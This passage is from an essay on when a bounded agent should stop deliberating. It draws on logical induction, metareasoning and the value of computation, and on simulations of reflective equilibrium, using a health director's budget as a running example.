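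Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that meets this standard and prove that its probabilities for each statement converge. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit without limit by buying at 40 and selling at 60. A logical inductor therefore can't swing forever between two values, as the director did between weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Similar arguments show that its limiting probabilities are coherent. It also learns to trust its future beliefs, and comes to assign high probability to the claim that its system won't produce a contradiction within a proof of a given length. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the inductor relies on probability instead of proof.

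Coherence is reached only in the limit, which makes it hard for an agent to decide when to stop. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can take an arbitrary provable statement and give a day after which its probability will stay above, say, 99 per cent. Suppose a formula did this for every such threshold. We could then search for a proof of any statement while watching its probability. If the statement was provable, we would eventually find a proof. If it wasn't, its probability would stay below some threshold short of 1, and we would eventually see it below that threshold after the formula's deadline. We could therefore decide whether any statement was provable, which is known to be impossible.

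A logical inductor can approach coherence although no one can calculate, in general, how close it is. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because the program uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to reason about. The inductor also assigns probabilities to logical statements, not moral weights. But an agent whose values depend on working out what its principles imply would still face the same uncertainty about those implications.

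### Stopping when a round changes little

In practice, an agent can stop when its latest round changes very little. The director did this when she ignored changes smaller than one percentage point. Whether this is safe depends on how her refinement step $R$ behaves.

Suppose there is a number $k$ below 1 such that, for any two sets of values, one round brings them closer together by at least that factor:

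$$|R(x) - R(y)| \le k\,|x - y|$$

Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. If the latest round moved her values by $d$, the next can move them by at most $kd$, the one after that by at most $k^2d$, and so on. The distance still to go is therefore at most

$$kd + k^2d + k^3d + \cdots = \frac{k}{1-k}\,d$$

If $k$ is 0.9 and the last change was 0.01, the fixed point is within 0.09 of the director's present weight, which is nine times the last change. If $k$ is 0.99, the same change puts the fixed point within 0.99 of her present weight, which barely narrows down a weight between 0 and 1. Her own map halves distances, so $k$ is 0.5 and the remaining distance is no larger than the last change.

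If the revision process is not a contraction, a small change in one round does not guarantee that she is close to where she will end up. Suppose each round lowers her weight by 0.005 until it reaches 0.3. If she starts at 0.8 and stops when a change is below 0.01, she will stop after one round, although another 99 would take her to 0.3. She could also go several rounds with little change and then come across an argument that moves her weight by 0.2.

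Engineers have studied the same test in control theory, where they use a method called value iteration to control a system in the way that minimizes a cost function. The method repeatedly improves an estimate of the cost, and engineers usually stop when two successive estimates are nearly equal. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, observe that researchers often don't show that this will ever happen, and that stopping doesn't by itself establish how good the final result is. They prove that the method stops after finitely many rounds and bound its error, using assumptions about the system that an engineer can test before starting. They also assume that every round is calculated exactly.

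The director can't test her own reflection in advance like this, but she can look for evidence about $k$. Her first three changes were 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, which suggests a factor of 0.5 if future arguments affect her as past ones did. She could also ask two deputies to start from weights of 0.2 and 0.9 and go through the same cases. If they finish one round 0.35 apart, they have halved the distance between them. If they are still 0.7 apart, $R$ isn't a contraction, and she can't conclude much from a small change in her own weight.

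Rawls's suggestion that one person might have several equilibria creates a further problem. If $R$ has two fixed points, it can't be a contraction over the whole range, because a round leaves both points where they are and so doesn't shrink the distance between them. $R$ might still be a contraction near each equilibrium. The director could then infer from a small last change, at most, that she is close to one of her equilibria, and only if she knew that she was already in a region where $R$ shrinks distances and that further rounds would keep her there.

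## The computational difficulty of estimating whether reflection pays

To apply the cost rule, the director only has to compare the marginal gain $\Delta_t$ with the cost $c$. She doesn't need to know whether her refinement step is a contraction or how many equilibria she has. In the examples so far, she had the odds she needed to calculate $\Delta_t$. A real director has to estimate it, which takes some of the time she is trying to save.

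Suppose another round of reflection costs 30,000 euros and is equally likely to improve her budget by 50,000 euros or not at all. The expected gain is 25,000 euros, which is less than the cost, so she should stop. But her finance officer offers to work out beforehand whether the round would improve the budget. She would then run it only if it would, so half of the time she would gain 20,000 euros after costs. The forecast is therefore worth 10,000 euros, and she should accept the offer if it costs less. This calculation assumes that the officer is always right. If she doubts that, she could check his past forecasts, but she would first have to decide whether checking them was worth her time.

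### Deciding how to decide

John Conlisk, Philippe Mongin, Bernard Walliser and other economists have written about this regress. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains why it threatens any theory in which an agent weighs the effort of deciding against the benefit. In such a theory, the agent chooses its actions imperfectly because choosing perfectly would take too much effort, but the theory assumes that it chooses its *way* of deciding perfectly, which may be just as hard. Adding a level at which the agent chooses how to choose a way of deciding only moves the assumption to that level.

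In Lipman's example, someone can take either 100 dollars or a prize worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. She has all the information she needs, but until she does the arithmetic she has to treat both answers as possible, even though one of them is logically impossible. She could also try to test the number on a calculator before choosing. If she isn't sure that the calculator can handle it, she could buy a book of algorithms, but she may be unsure about the book too.

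Given a list of options $O$, let $F(O)$ be that list plus every way the agent could reduce her uncertainty about the options on it. Lipman proves that some list always satisfies $F(O) = O$, so that nothing remains to be added. Such a list is a fixed point made up of options, not values. Applying $F$ repeatedly may not reach it, even in the limit of infinitely many applications, but one can always reach it by taking that limit and continuing to apply $F$ from there.

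The agent doesn't go through this sequence. An economist does, in order to describe the agent. Once the description includes all her options and how good each one seems to her, Lipman argues, we have to assume that she takes the one that seems best. It is therefore consistent to describe a bounded agent as using the best decision procedure, as long as "best" means best as she sees it. (Lipman notes that Mongin and Walliser took a different approach and reached different conclusions.)

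This solves the economist's problem but not the director's. Lipman allows that an agent's perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". If the director wrongly thinks another round would be useless, she will stop, and on Lipman's account she has chosen optimally given how things seem to her. The result doesn't help her estimate the value of another round or check that estimate. London and Mohseni leave her with the same task, because their agent starts with the distribution $\mu$, which a bounded agent has to come up with herself.

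### The value of a computation

Computer scientists have worked on how to make such estimates in practice. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with a value of its own. Carlin (2012), in *Decision-Theoretic Meta-reasoning in Partially Observable and Decentralized Settings*, sets out their definitions. Let $a$ be the action the agent would take now, $a'$ the action it would take after a computation, and $U'$ its estimate of utility after the computation. If the only cost is time, the value of the computation is

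$$\mathbb{E}\big[U'(a') - U'(a)\big] - \text{cost of the time it takes}$$

Russell and Wefald's definition measures both actions by the later estimate. In the director's case, the month of reflection would move village care from 10 to either 14 or 6, while town vaccines stay at 9. The definition gives a gain of 1.5 before costs, the same figure she got earlier when she measured by her later values. It therefore assumes that the gain should be measured by later values. That assumption makes sense for a chess program, because its later estimates of a move use more information about the same position.

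Many computations don't change the agent's choice until it combines them with others, and a complete definition of a computation's value has to allow for this. *Learning to select computations* (2017) does so by defining the value as the expected improvement from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole optimal sequence. To value one step this way, the agent has to know what it should do after every possible result, but it needs the step's value to work that out.

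Russell and Wefald avoided this circle with their single-step assumption. They valued each computation as if the agent would perform at most one more computation and then act. Under this assumption, the value of a round is $\Delta_t - c$, so the cost rule as stated so far is their approximation. This approximation can stop an agent too early, as it did with the head of the foundation, who rejected the first of two useful sources, but it needs much less calculation than the complete definition.

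### Choosing computations optimally

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) set out the full problem in *Selecting Computations*. A state in their model is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state, the agent can perform another computation, which lowers its utility by $c$, or stop and take the option with the highest expected utility. The solution is the best policy, which specifies for every state whether to stop and, if not, which computation to perform next.

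The number of states grows exponentially with the number of questions. A question with two possible answers can be unexamined or have either answer, so two such questions give nine states and twenty give $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. Examining all twenty would take only twenty steps, so the director could easily spend more effort planning her reflection than reflecting.

She can't always simplify the problem by scoring each question separately and starting with the highest score, because the best starting question can depend on the value of an option she doesn't need to examine. One of Hay and colleagues' examples shows this with nine states. In the director's terms, village care is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and town vaccines are equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. She can find out the true value of either for 0.2. She already knows the value of a third option. If it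 is worth 0, she should examine village care first, for an expected net gain of 0.05, compared with 0.0125 if she starts with vaccines. If it is worth 1, she should start with vaccines, for an expected net gain of 0.2 instead of about 0.14.

Hay and colleagues also show that when the single-step rule gives "continue", the optimal policy continues too. When the rule gives "stop", the optimal policy may still continue, unless the rule would also give "stop" in every state the agent could reach by computing further. So the director can act on a "continue" from the cost rule if her probabilities are right, but she should look further ahead before acting on a "stop".

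In some problems she can do this with fairly little computation. Suppose one option has a known chance $\lambda$ of success, while the other's chance could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. She can simulate the unknown option as often as she likes, but each simulation lowers her payoff by $c$. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy never uses more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.01, the limit is 22. The time needed to calculate the policy grows with $1/c^2$, so halving $c$ makes the calculation take about four times as long.

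### A limit on the expected number of steps

An agent can limit the length of its reflection without calculating the optimal policy. Let $N$ be the number of steps it will take before stopping, which may depend on what it finds. Let $V_0$ be the value of its best option now, $V_N$ the value of its best option when it stops, and $V^*$ the value of the best option for an agent that knew everything relevant. The expected result of following a policy is

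$$\mathbb{E}[V_N] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$$

The agent could also act at once and get $V_0$, so the optimal policy must do at least that well:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_N] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N] \ge V_0$$

An agent that knew everything could still choose whatever it would have chosen at step $N$, so $\mathbb{E}[V_N] \le \mathbb{E}[V^*]$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[V^*] - V_0}{c}$$

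The numerator is the value of perfect information. Hay and colleagues state this bound for any problem of the kind they describe.

Suppose the director's best option is worth 10, and she is sure that no budget could be worth more than 14, so perfect information is worth at most 4. If each round costs 0.4, the optimal policy takes at most 10 rounds on average. This bound can be far above the optimal number of rounds. In the earlier example, the gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on added up to 4 in the limit, but the agent did best to stop after three rounds.

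Still, the bound is useful because the director can apply it without predicting what the next round will bring. She only has to know roughly how much better her budget could possibly be. The bound also holds for any policy that does at least as well as acting at once, not just the optimal one. So any plan that she expects to take more than ten rounds is worse than not reflecting at all.

The bound applies to the average number of steps, and a particular run can be longer. We can adapt an example from Hay and colleagues to show this. Vaccines are worth 1/2, and nurses are equally likely to be worth 1/3 or 2/3. The director thinks through one case at a time, and each case favours nurses with a probability equal to what they are worth. If we add to the example a deduction of 0.006 from the value of her choice for each case she considers, her best policy is to continue until the cases on one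 side outnumber those on the other by two. Perfect information is worth 1/12, so the bound is about 13.9 cases, and on average she will need only 3.6. But whenever the two sides are level, there is a 4/9 chance that the next two cases will cancel out. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, which appears to be an error.) About once in 130 times she will need 14 cases or more, and no number of cases is certain to be enough.

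### Paying to check on progress

In the models so far, the agent always knows how good its best option is. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, considered what to do when finding this out takes time. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return an answer, and its answers improve the longer it runs. A draft budget is similar, since the director could submit it on any day and it should get better as her staff work on it.

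Hansen and Zilberstein describe the algorithm's progress with a table, estimated from earlier runs, that gives the probability of moving from each level of quality to each other level after some further time. A program can then work backwards from the last possible moment to calculate whether to continue at each time and quality level. With $m$ levels of quality and $n$ time steps, this takes on the order of $m^2n$ operations, or 10,000 for ten levels and a hundred time steps. The program does this calculation once, before the algorithm starts, and afterwards only looks up the answer.

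This is a practical way out of the regress. Nobody proves that the effort of building the table was optimal, but if the agent uses the table for thousands of similar problems, the effort per problem is small.

When a check costs $C$, the agent also has to decide how long to run before looking. Let $q$ be the present quality, $t$ the time, and $U(q,t)$ the utility of acting on an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$. The value of the best plan is

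$$V(q,t) = \max_{\Delta t}\; \max\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[U(q', t+\Delta t)\big],\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(q', t+\Delta t)\big] - C \Big\}$$

where $q'$ is the quality after a further time $\Delta t$. The first expression is the value of running for $\Delta t$ and then acting without looking. The second is the value of running for $\Delta t$, paying for a check and then deciding again.

For example, the director has a budget worth 10 and asks two deputies to improve it. Each day of their work costs 1. They have an even chance of making good progress, in which case the budget is worth 12 after one day and 15 after two. Otherwise it stays at 10. She can check their progress only by reading the draft carefully, which costs $C$.

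| Plan | Good progress | No progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the budget now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One day, no check | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Two days, no check | 13 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Check after one day, continue only if it went well | 13 − $C$ | 9 − $C$ | 11 − $C$ |

She should read the draft if that costs less than 0.5. If it costs more, she should let the deputies work for two days without looking. So when monitoring costs enough, a fixed budget of rounds can be the best policy even for an agent that could monitor its progress.

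Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the single-step rule is optimal under two conditions. First, once a further step isn't worth taking, no later step will be either, which is essentially the monotone case. Second, calculating the estimate takes negligible time. An agent that needs significant time to estimate $\Delta_t$ can't rely on this result.

They also point out that an agent may be unable to measure the quality of its answer while it is still working. Suppose a program is looking for the shortest route through a list of cities, and its current route is 250 kilometres long. It can't tell from the length alone whether this route is the best possible or two and a half times as long as the shortest one, because it hasn't found the shortest one yet. For some problems, a program can calculate a limit on how far its answer is from the best one and use that limit as a substitute measure of quality.

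### An estimator that continued for too long

Horsch and Poole (1999), in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, tried to estimate the remaining gain for an algorithm that works a little like London and Mohseni's refinement. The algorithm builds a policy for an agent that makes observations and then acts. The first policy ignores every observation, such as "always go north". Each refinement step picks one situation and splits it by a further observation, so the policy might become "go north unless there is a wall to the north".

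The algorithm knows what its present policy is worth but not what the next step will add. A step may also add nothing by itself and still make a later gain possible. Horsch and Poole therefore didn't rely on the immediate gain. They estimated the total gain still available and divided it equally among the steps the algorithm could take next:

$$\text{estimated gain from a step} = \frac{\hat V^* - V}{n}$$

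Here $V$ is the value of the present policy, $\hat V^*$ is an estimate of the value of the best possible policy, and $n$ is the number of situations in the present policy that the algorithm could split.

To get $\hat V^*$, they ran the algorithm on 100 small, randomly generated problems, each with one decision and eight yes-or-no observations. From the data after the tenth step, they fitted a formula that predicts the value of the best policy from the value of the current policy and a measure of how promising the next refinement looks. They fitted a second formula to 40 problems set in small mazes. They then tested both formulas on 16 larger problems, in which an agent had ten moves to reach a goal in a maze and received 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. In most of these problems, the agent's sensors and movements were unreliable.

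Horsch and Poole show the full calculation for one of the 16 problems, with a cost that grew exponentially with the number of steps. Value minus cost was highest after 3 steps. They had wanted to avoid stopping too early, but in this case they would have stopped too late, at step 10 using the formula from the random problems and at step 6 using the formula from the small mazes.

They hadn't established why, but their formula makes two assumptions that could each inflate the estimate. One is that $\hat V^*$ is accurate. By the end of the runs, the estimates from the random problems were higher than the value of the best known policy in all 16 maze problems. In two of these, the best possible value was known to be 1, and the estimates were 1.07 and 1.08. This kind of error matters more as the policy improves. If the best possible value is 14 and the estimate is 15, an agent at 10 thinks it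 can gain 5 when it can gain 4. An agent at 13.9 thinks it can gain 1.1 when it can gain only 0.1.

The formula also assumes that the remaining gain is spread evenly over the $n$ available steps. But each split creates new situations that the algorithm could split, so reaching the best policy may take many more than $n$ steps. If 4 units of gain remain and the algorithm has ten splits available now but needs forty to reach the best policy, the average gain per step is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.4. This probably contributed to the error in the example, where the small-maze formula recommended twice as many steps as it should have even though its final estimate, about 0.66, was slightly below the 0.681 of the best known policy.

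The example shows that knowing the exact value of the present policy isn't enough to decide when to stop, and the director doesn't even know exactly how good her present budget is. One example with an invented cost function can't show how often such estimators overshoot.

### What is different about values

Horsch and Poole could tell that 1.07 was wrong because no score in their mazes can exceed 1. Hay and colleagues also had an outside check when they tested a stopping rule in the board game Go, because they could judge every part of their program by whether it helped win games. The program stopped simulating a position when its estimate of the value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. They set the threshold by trying several values and counting wins over 1,000 games for each. At the best setting, the program won 64 per cent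 of its games against a standard method. It also chose its simulations differently from that method, so the result can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone.

A director who reflects on her values has no such score. In the example where village care falls from 10 to 6, she switches to vaccines, which gains 3 by her later values and loses 1 by her earlier ones. If she records each round's gain, she has to choose which of these numbers to write down. If she always uses her later values, the record can't show that a round made her values worse. An estimator that was too optimistic in the way Horsch and Poole's was could stay that way for years, and her record would seem to confirm its estimates.

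Her past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. Hansen and Zilberstein's tables come from many runs of the same algorithm on similar problems, but the director has only one run, and each round of reflection may change how she reflects in the next. Their method also assumes that future progress depends only on the present quality of the answer. This assumption fails for the director who read two memos and grew more attached to her view after the first, because the second memo's effect depends on her attachment as well as her present weight. She could add her attachment to the description of her state, but she would then need to measure it and collect statistics on its effects.

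Even the bound on expected steps becomes less reliable. The director got a value of 4 by assuming that no budget could be worth more than 14. That assumption may be safe while she is choosing between ways of providing village care. But if reflection might convince her that animal welfare matters 10,000 times as much as she thought, the limit of 14 no longer holds, and the bound may allow thousands of rounds.

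London and Mohseni mention an approach from the 1970s, by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, that treats a person's values as an unknown quantity she learns about by ordinary statistical updating. The methods above would then apply, but only if her values are settled enough to be learned about. Gloor denies that values are this settled when he describes them as under-defined.

The director can do somewhat better by recording only the gains that don't depend on her weight. When she split village care and found that nurses travelling by car would save more lives than town vaccines and also reach more villagers, this was an improvement at any weight between 0 and 1. She can count a round as a success if it produces such an improvement. If she starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and $s$ of her first $n$ rounds succeed, her estimated probability that the next round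 succeeds is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. After eight rounds without a success, it is 1 in 10. If a success is worth about 300,000 euros and a round costs 30,000, the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost, and she should stop under the single-step rule.

That "stop" may be premature, because a success in the ninth round would raise her estimate for the tenth, and this possibility has some value. But the formula also assumes that every round has the same chance of success. If she made the easiest discoveries first, her record will make the next round look better than it is. She also has to assign a value to a success, which again requires her weight.

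## Computer simulations of agents seeking reflective equilibrium

The director goes through her own reflection only once, so she can't see where a different starting opinion would have led her. A computer can run a simplified version of the process thousands of times. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, made this possible by replacing words like "fit" and "balance" with formulas that a program can calculate. Their model is mainly relevant to the coherence rule, because it leaves out the time and effort that reflection takes.

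### The model

The model starts with a *sentence pool*, a fixed list of sentences about some topic together with their negations. A fixed list of valid arguments connects them. Beisbart and colleagues' examples use seven sentences with no particular meaning, but we can read them as opinions the health director might hold:

- $s_1$: The fund should save as many lives as possible.
- $s_2$: The fund should help the worst off first.
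- $s_3$: It should buy vaccines for the towns.
- $s_4$: It should close Dorn's clinic.
- $s_5$: It should keep a reserve for outbreaks.
- $s_6$: It should send nurses to the villages.
- $s_7$: It should pay for villagers to travel to hospital.

In the examples, $s_1$ implies $s_3$, $s_4$, $s_5$ and the negation of $s_6$, while $s_2$ implies $s_5$, $s_6$, $s_7$ and the negation of $s_4$. Saving the most lives therefore requires closing Dorn's clinic, but helping the worst off first requires keeping it open, so the two principles can't both be true.

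The agent's *commitments* $C$ are the sentences it accepts. It may have no opinion on some sentences. It can never accept both a sentence and its negation, but it can hold a less obvious contradiction, such as accepting both $s_2$ and $s_4$. The agent also has a *theory* $T$, a set of principles meant to systematize the commitments. Any sentence can be a principle, but a theory must be fully consistent. The *content* of a theory is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

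A score $Z$, which the paper calls the achievement function, measures how good a pair of commitments and theory is, given the agent's initial commitments $C_0$:

$$Z(C,T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C \mid C_0)$$

The three weights add up to 1, and each part has a maximum of 1.

*Account*, $A$, measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The agent gets a penalty of 1 for each sentence on which it has an opinion that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies or contradicts but on which the agent has no opinion. If the penalties add up to $D$ and there are $N$ sentences (not counting negations), then $A = 1 - (D/N)^2$.

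*Faithfulness*, $F$, uses the same formula, with a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments carry no penalty. *Systematicity*, $S$, is higher for theories that imply a lot from few principles. For a theory with $p$ principles and $m$ sentences in its content, $S = 1 - ((p-1)/m)^2$, and a theory with no principles scores 0.

The agent then alternates between two adjustments. It first holds its commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest $Z$. Then it holds the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest $Z$. If several candidates tie, the agent keeps its current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. In the terms used so far, each pair of adjustments is a refinement step $R$, and the agent stops at a fixed point of $R$, where neither adjustment changes anything.

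### One run from start to finish

In the most interesting of the paper's four examples, the agent begins with $s_3$ to $s_7$. The director wants vaccines, the closure of Dorn's clinic, a reserve, nurses and travel payments, and she has no principle behind any of it. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. Applying the formulas to each step gives these scores:

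| Step | Change | $A$ | $S$ | $F$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts the theory "help the worst off first" and "buy vaccines" | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts everything the theory implies, which means keeping Dorn's clinic open | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops "buy vaccines" as a principle | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops "buy vaccines" as a commitment | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
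| 5 and 6 | None | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

After step 2, her commitments match her theory exactly, but she can still simplify the theory by giving up a principle that covers only one case. This leaves her opinion about vaccines unsupported, so she gives that up too. The last two steps only confirm that nothing is left to change.

The outcome also depends on chance. In step 1, the theory made up of "save as many lives as possible" and "pay for travel" has the same score as the theory in the table, so the program chooses between them at random. If it picks the theory that isn't in the table, the director ends up with "save as many lives as possible" as her only principle, closes Dorn's clinic and sends no nurses. The final score is again 0.992.

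### Why the process always ends

An agent replaces its theory or its commitments only if the new ones score higher, and keeps what it has in a tie. Every change therefore raises $Z$, so the agent can never return to an earlier state, where $Z$ was lower. A finite sentence pool allows only finitely many states, so the agent must eventually stop.

This is why an agent in the model can't swing between two positions as the director did between weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The proof relies on $Z$ staying the same, with faithfulness always measured against the *initial* commitments. If faithfulness were measured against last week's commitments instead, she would be maximizing a different score each round, and the proof would no longer guarantee that she stops.

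### Stopping without reaching the best state

Beisbart and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "equilibrium". The first is a fixed point. The second is a global optimum, which here is a state with the highest possible $Z$ for the agent's initial commitments. The third is a *full equilibrium*, which is a global optimum in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

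The process can stop at a fixed point that is neither of the other two. Suppose the director uses the same weights but starts with only two commitments, to buy vaccines and to keep a reserve. The principle "save as many lives as possible" implies both, but it also settles four sentences she has no opinion about, for a penalty of 1.2. The theory "buy vaccines" does not imply keeping the reserve, for a penalty of 1. She therefore adopts "buy vaccines" (or "keep a reserve", which ties with it). Next she drops her commitment to the reserve, because keeping an unsupported commitment would reduce account more than dropping it reduces faithfulness. Her theory and her only commitment are now both "buy vaccines", and $Z$ is 0.998. Neither adjustment can improve on this, so she stops.

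The global optimum is to adopt "save as many lives as possible" as her theory and accept everything it implies. This keeps both of her initial commitments and earns the maximum score of 1. She can't reach it because she would have to change her theory and her commitments together. If she changed only the theory, she would have no opinion on most of what it implies, and if she changed only the commitments, her existing theory wouldn't support them.

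This example also shows a weakness in the formula for systematicity. Any theory with a single principle scores 1, even if that principle implies only itself.

The account term can trap an agent at a fixed point that isn't a global optimum. Beisbart and colleagues prove that when the term's weight is 0, every fixed point is a global optimum, because the agent can then choose its theory and its commitments independently. The same is true when account has all the weight. They also prove that each global optimum can be reached from at least one set of initial commitments, but an agent that started from a different set may not reach it.

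Even a global optimum can contain a contradiction. In another of the paper's examples, the agent starts with $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$, so the director wants to help the worst off first and also to close Dorn's clinic. She adopts the theory "save as many lives as possible", which conflicts with her commitment to the worst off. Keeping that commitment would lower her score by $0.35/49$ in account, while rejecting it lowers her score by only $0.1/49$ in faithfulness, so she rejects it and removes the contradiction. But if we swap the weights of account and faithfulness, keeping the commitment lowers her score less than rejecting it. She then stops with both the theory and the commitment, and no other state has a higher score.

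The model's stopping condition is weaker than the coherence rule, which also rules out contradictions. With the swapped weights, the agent would have to continue under the coherence rule, but neither adjustment would change anything.

### How many possibilities the agent has to consider

An agent can accept a sentence, reject it or have no opinion. Seven sentences therefore allow $3^7 = 2{,}187$ sets of commitments, and twenty allow $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. The number of possible theories is smaller because inconsistent ones don't count, but it also grows exponentially.

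To confirm that she is at a fixed point, the director has to compare her theory with every other theory and her commitments with every other set of commitments, which is at most 4,374 candidates for seven sentences. To confirm a global optimum by the same method, she would have to compare every pair of a theory and a set of commitments, or up to 4.8 million pairs. With twenty sentences, there could be about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ pairs. A bounded agent might therefore be able to verify a fixed point for many more sentences than it could verify a global optimum.

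These counts assume that she goes through every candidate. Once she knows what her theory implies, she can find the best commitments without trying them all, because $Z$ depends only on how many opinions she keeps, drops, reverses and adds. There is no obvious shortcut like this for finding the best theory, and even checking whether a proposed theory is consistent is NP-complete in general.

Beisbart and colleagues accept that their adjustments are very demanding and often too sweeping to resemble the piecemeal revision Goodman described. They suggest letting the agent change at most one commitment at a time. They point out that this would alter only the process, because the score would still define which states are best.

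### What happened in larger simulations

Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations on the seven-sentence structure. When they varied the initial commitments at random, 95 per cent of the fixed points were global optima, and 75 per cent of those were full equilibria. When they used the four examples and varied the weights, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. Given these results, an agent that has stopped changing its mind can be fairly confident that it has found the best state available to it.

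A wider test undermines that confidence. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) generated pools of six, seven, eight or nine sentences plus their negations. For each size, they created 50 random networks of arguments and 20 random sets of initial commitments, about 55 per cent of which were consistent. Combining these with 36 sets of weights and four variants of the model gave 576,000 set-ups. When there was a tie, they followed every branch instead of choosing one at random.

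The four variants come from changing two features of the model. Freivogel and Cacean note that the original paper gives no reason for squaring the penalties, so two variants use a linear score, with $1-x$ in place of $1-x^2$. With seven sentences, one mismatch then lowers account by 1/7 instead of 1/49. The other change limits the search. The agent in the original model considers every possible theory and set of commitments at each adjustment, but in the local variants it considers only those it can reach by changing its attitude to a single sentence.

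The table gives percentages, counting each distinct fixed point of a set-up once.

| Variant | Fixed points that were global optima | Global optima that the process reached | Fixed points that were full equilibria | Fixed points with consistent commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, full search (original) | 76 | 49 | 9 | 73 |
| Linear, full search | 73 | 33 | 23 | 73 |
| Squared, local search | 33 | 27 | 5 | 69 |
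| Linear, local search | 45 | 14 | 20 | 82 |

In the original variant, about one fixed point in four was not a global optimum, compared with one in twenty in the first set of 500 runs. The weights don't explain the difference, because only 66 and 57 per cent of the original variant's fixed points were global optima under Freivogel and Cacean's two sets of weights closest to the first paper's. Those sets have 0.3 and 0.4 on account, 0.6 and 0.5 on systematicity, and 0.1 on faithfulness. A more likely explanation is that the first paper used an unusually tidy structure, in which two rival principles each imply four other sentences, while a random network seldom contains such good principles.

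The second column shows how many of the best states, or global optima, an agent could find. A set-up had about five on average, and even an agent that followed every branch of the original process would have found only about half of them. The director could therefore reach one of her best states without learning of the others, some of which might support a different budget.

Full equilibria were rare even among global optima, at 11.5 per cent with the squared score and 27.5 per cent with the linear one. The chapter *Full RE States* doesn't treat this as a failure in itself, because a less perfect state may be good enough for someone who wants to understand a subject or make up her mind. But if justification requires a full equilibrium, an agent that stops at a fixed point usually lacks justification. The share also fell as the sentence pool grew, which is discouraging because real moral questions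 involve far more than nine sentences.

### Do the simulated agents remove contradictions?

The score does not reward consistency directly. The agent has to choose a consistent theory, and the account term then rewards commitments that fit that theory. Freivogel and Cacean tested whether this was enough to make the commitments consistent.

Agents that started out consistent nearly always stayed that way, with only 1 to 5 per cent of their fixed points containing a contradiction, depending on the variant. When agents started with a contradiction, 54 per cent of the fixed points they reached in the original variant were still inconsistent. The figure was similar for two of the other variants and 36 per cent for the linear variant with local search.

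Much of this depends on how the agent weighs account against faithfulness. With the linear score, agents always removed the contradictions when account had the greater weight and never when faithfulness did. The same comparison explains the director's choice about the worst off. Keeping a commitment that clashes with the theory lowers her score for account by a fixed amount, and giving it up lowers her score for faithfulness by a fixed amount, so her choice depends on which weight is larger. With the squared score, each additional mismatch lowers the score more than the last, so agents shift gradually from keeping contradictions to removing them as the weight on account increases.

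Philosophers have criticized reflective equilibrium as too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, and the simulations support them. But then the director can't defend her result just by saying that she followed the method. She would also have to justify the weight she gave her initial opinions, and the model doesn't specify what that weight should be.

### Searching only nearby

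An agent that searches locally compares far fewer candidate sets of commitments. At each adjustment, it can change its attitude to one sentence in one of two ways or change nothing, so $n$ sentences give at most $2n+1$ candidates. That is 15 candidates for seven sentences, compared with 2,187 in a full search, and 41 for twenty sentences, compared with about 3.5 billion.

An agent with a local search needs more adjustments to cover the same distance. According to *General Ensemble Properties*, a chapter of the same technical report, agents with a full search often changed their commitments only once before they stopped. Agents with a local search took many more steps, and the number grew with the size of the pool. Even so, a local search considers far fewer candidates. With nine sentences, fifty local adjustments would involve fewer than a thousand, while a single full search through the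 commitments involves 19,683.

With a local search, the agent can no longer make a change that raises its score only when made all at once. Suppose the director's theory is "help the worst off first" and she would do better with "save as many lives as possible". A full search lets her swap the principles in a single adjustment, but in a local search she would have to either drop the old principle first, which leaves her with no theory and a systematicity of 0, or add the new one first, which makes her theory inconsistent. She could also reach the new principle through some other theory, but only if each step raised her score. Otherwise she keeps her current theory. She had the same problem with her network of principles and judgements, which she could improve only by changing two opinions at once.

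With the squared score, limiting the search cut the share of fixed points that were global optima from 76 to 33 per cent. This share fell as the pool grew for both local variants, but stayed roughly stable for the full search. Freivogel and Cacean find this somewhat worrying, because a full search takes too much computation on larger pools. They suggest that letting the agent change more than one sentence at a time might help, but leave this to future work.

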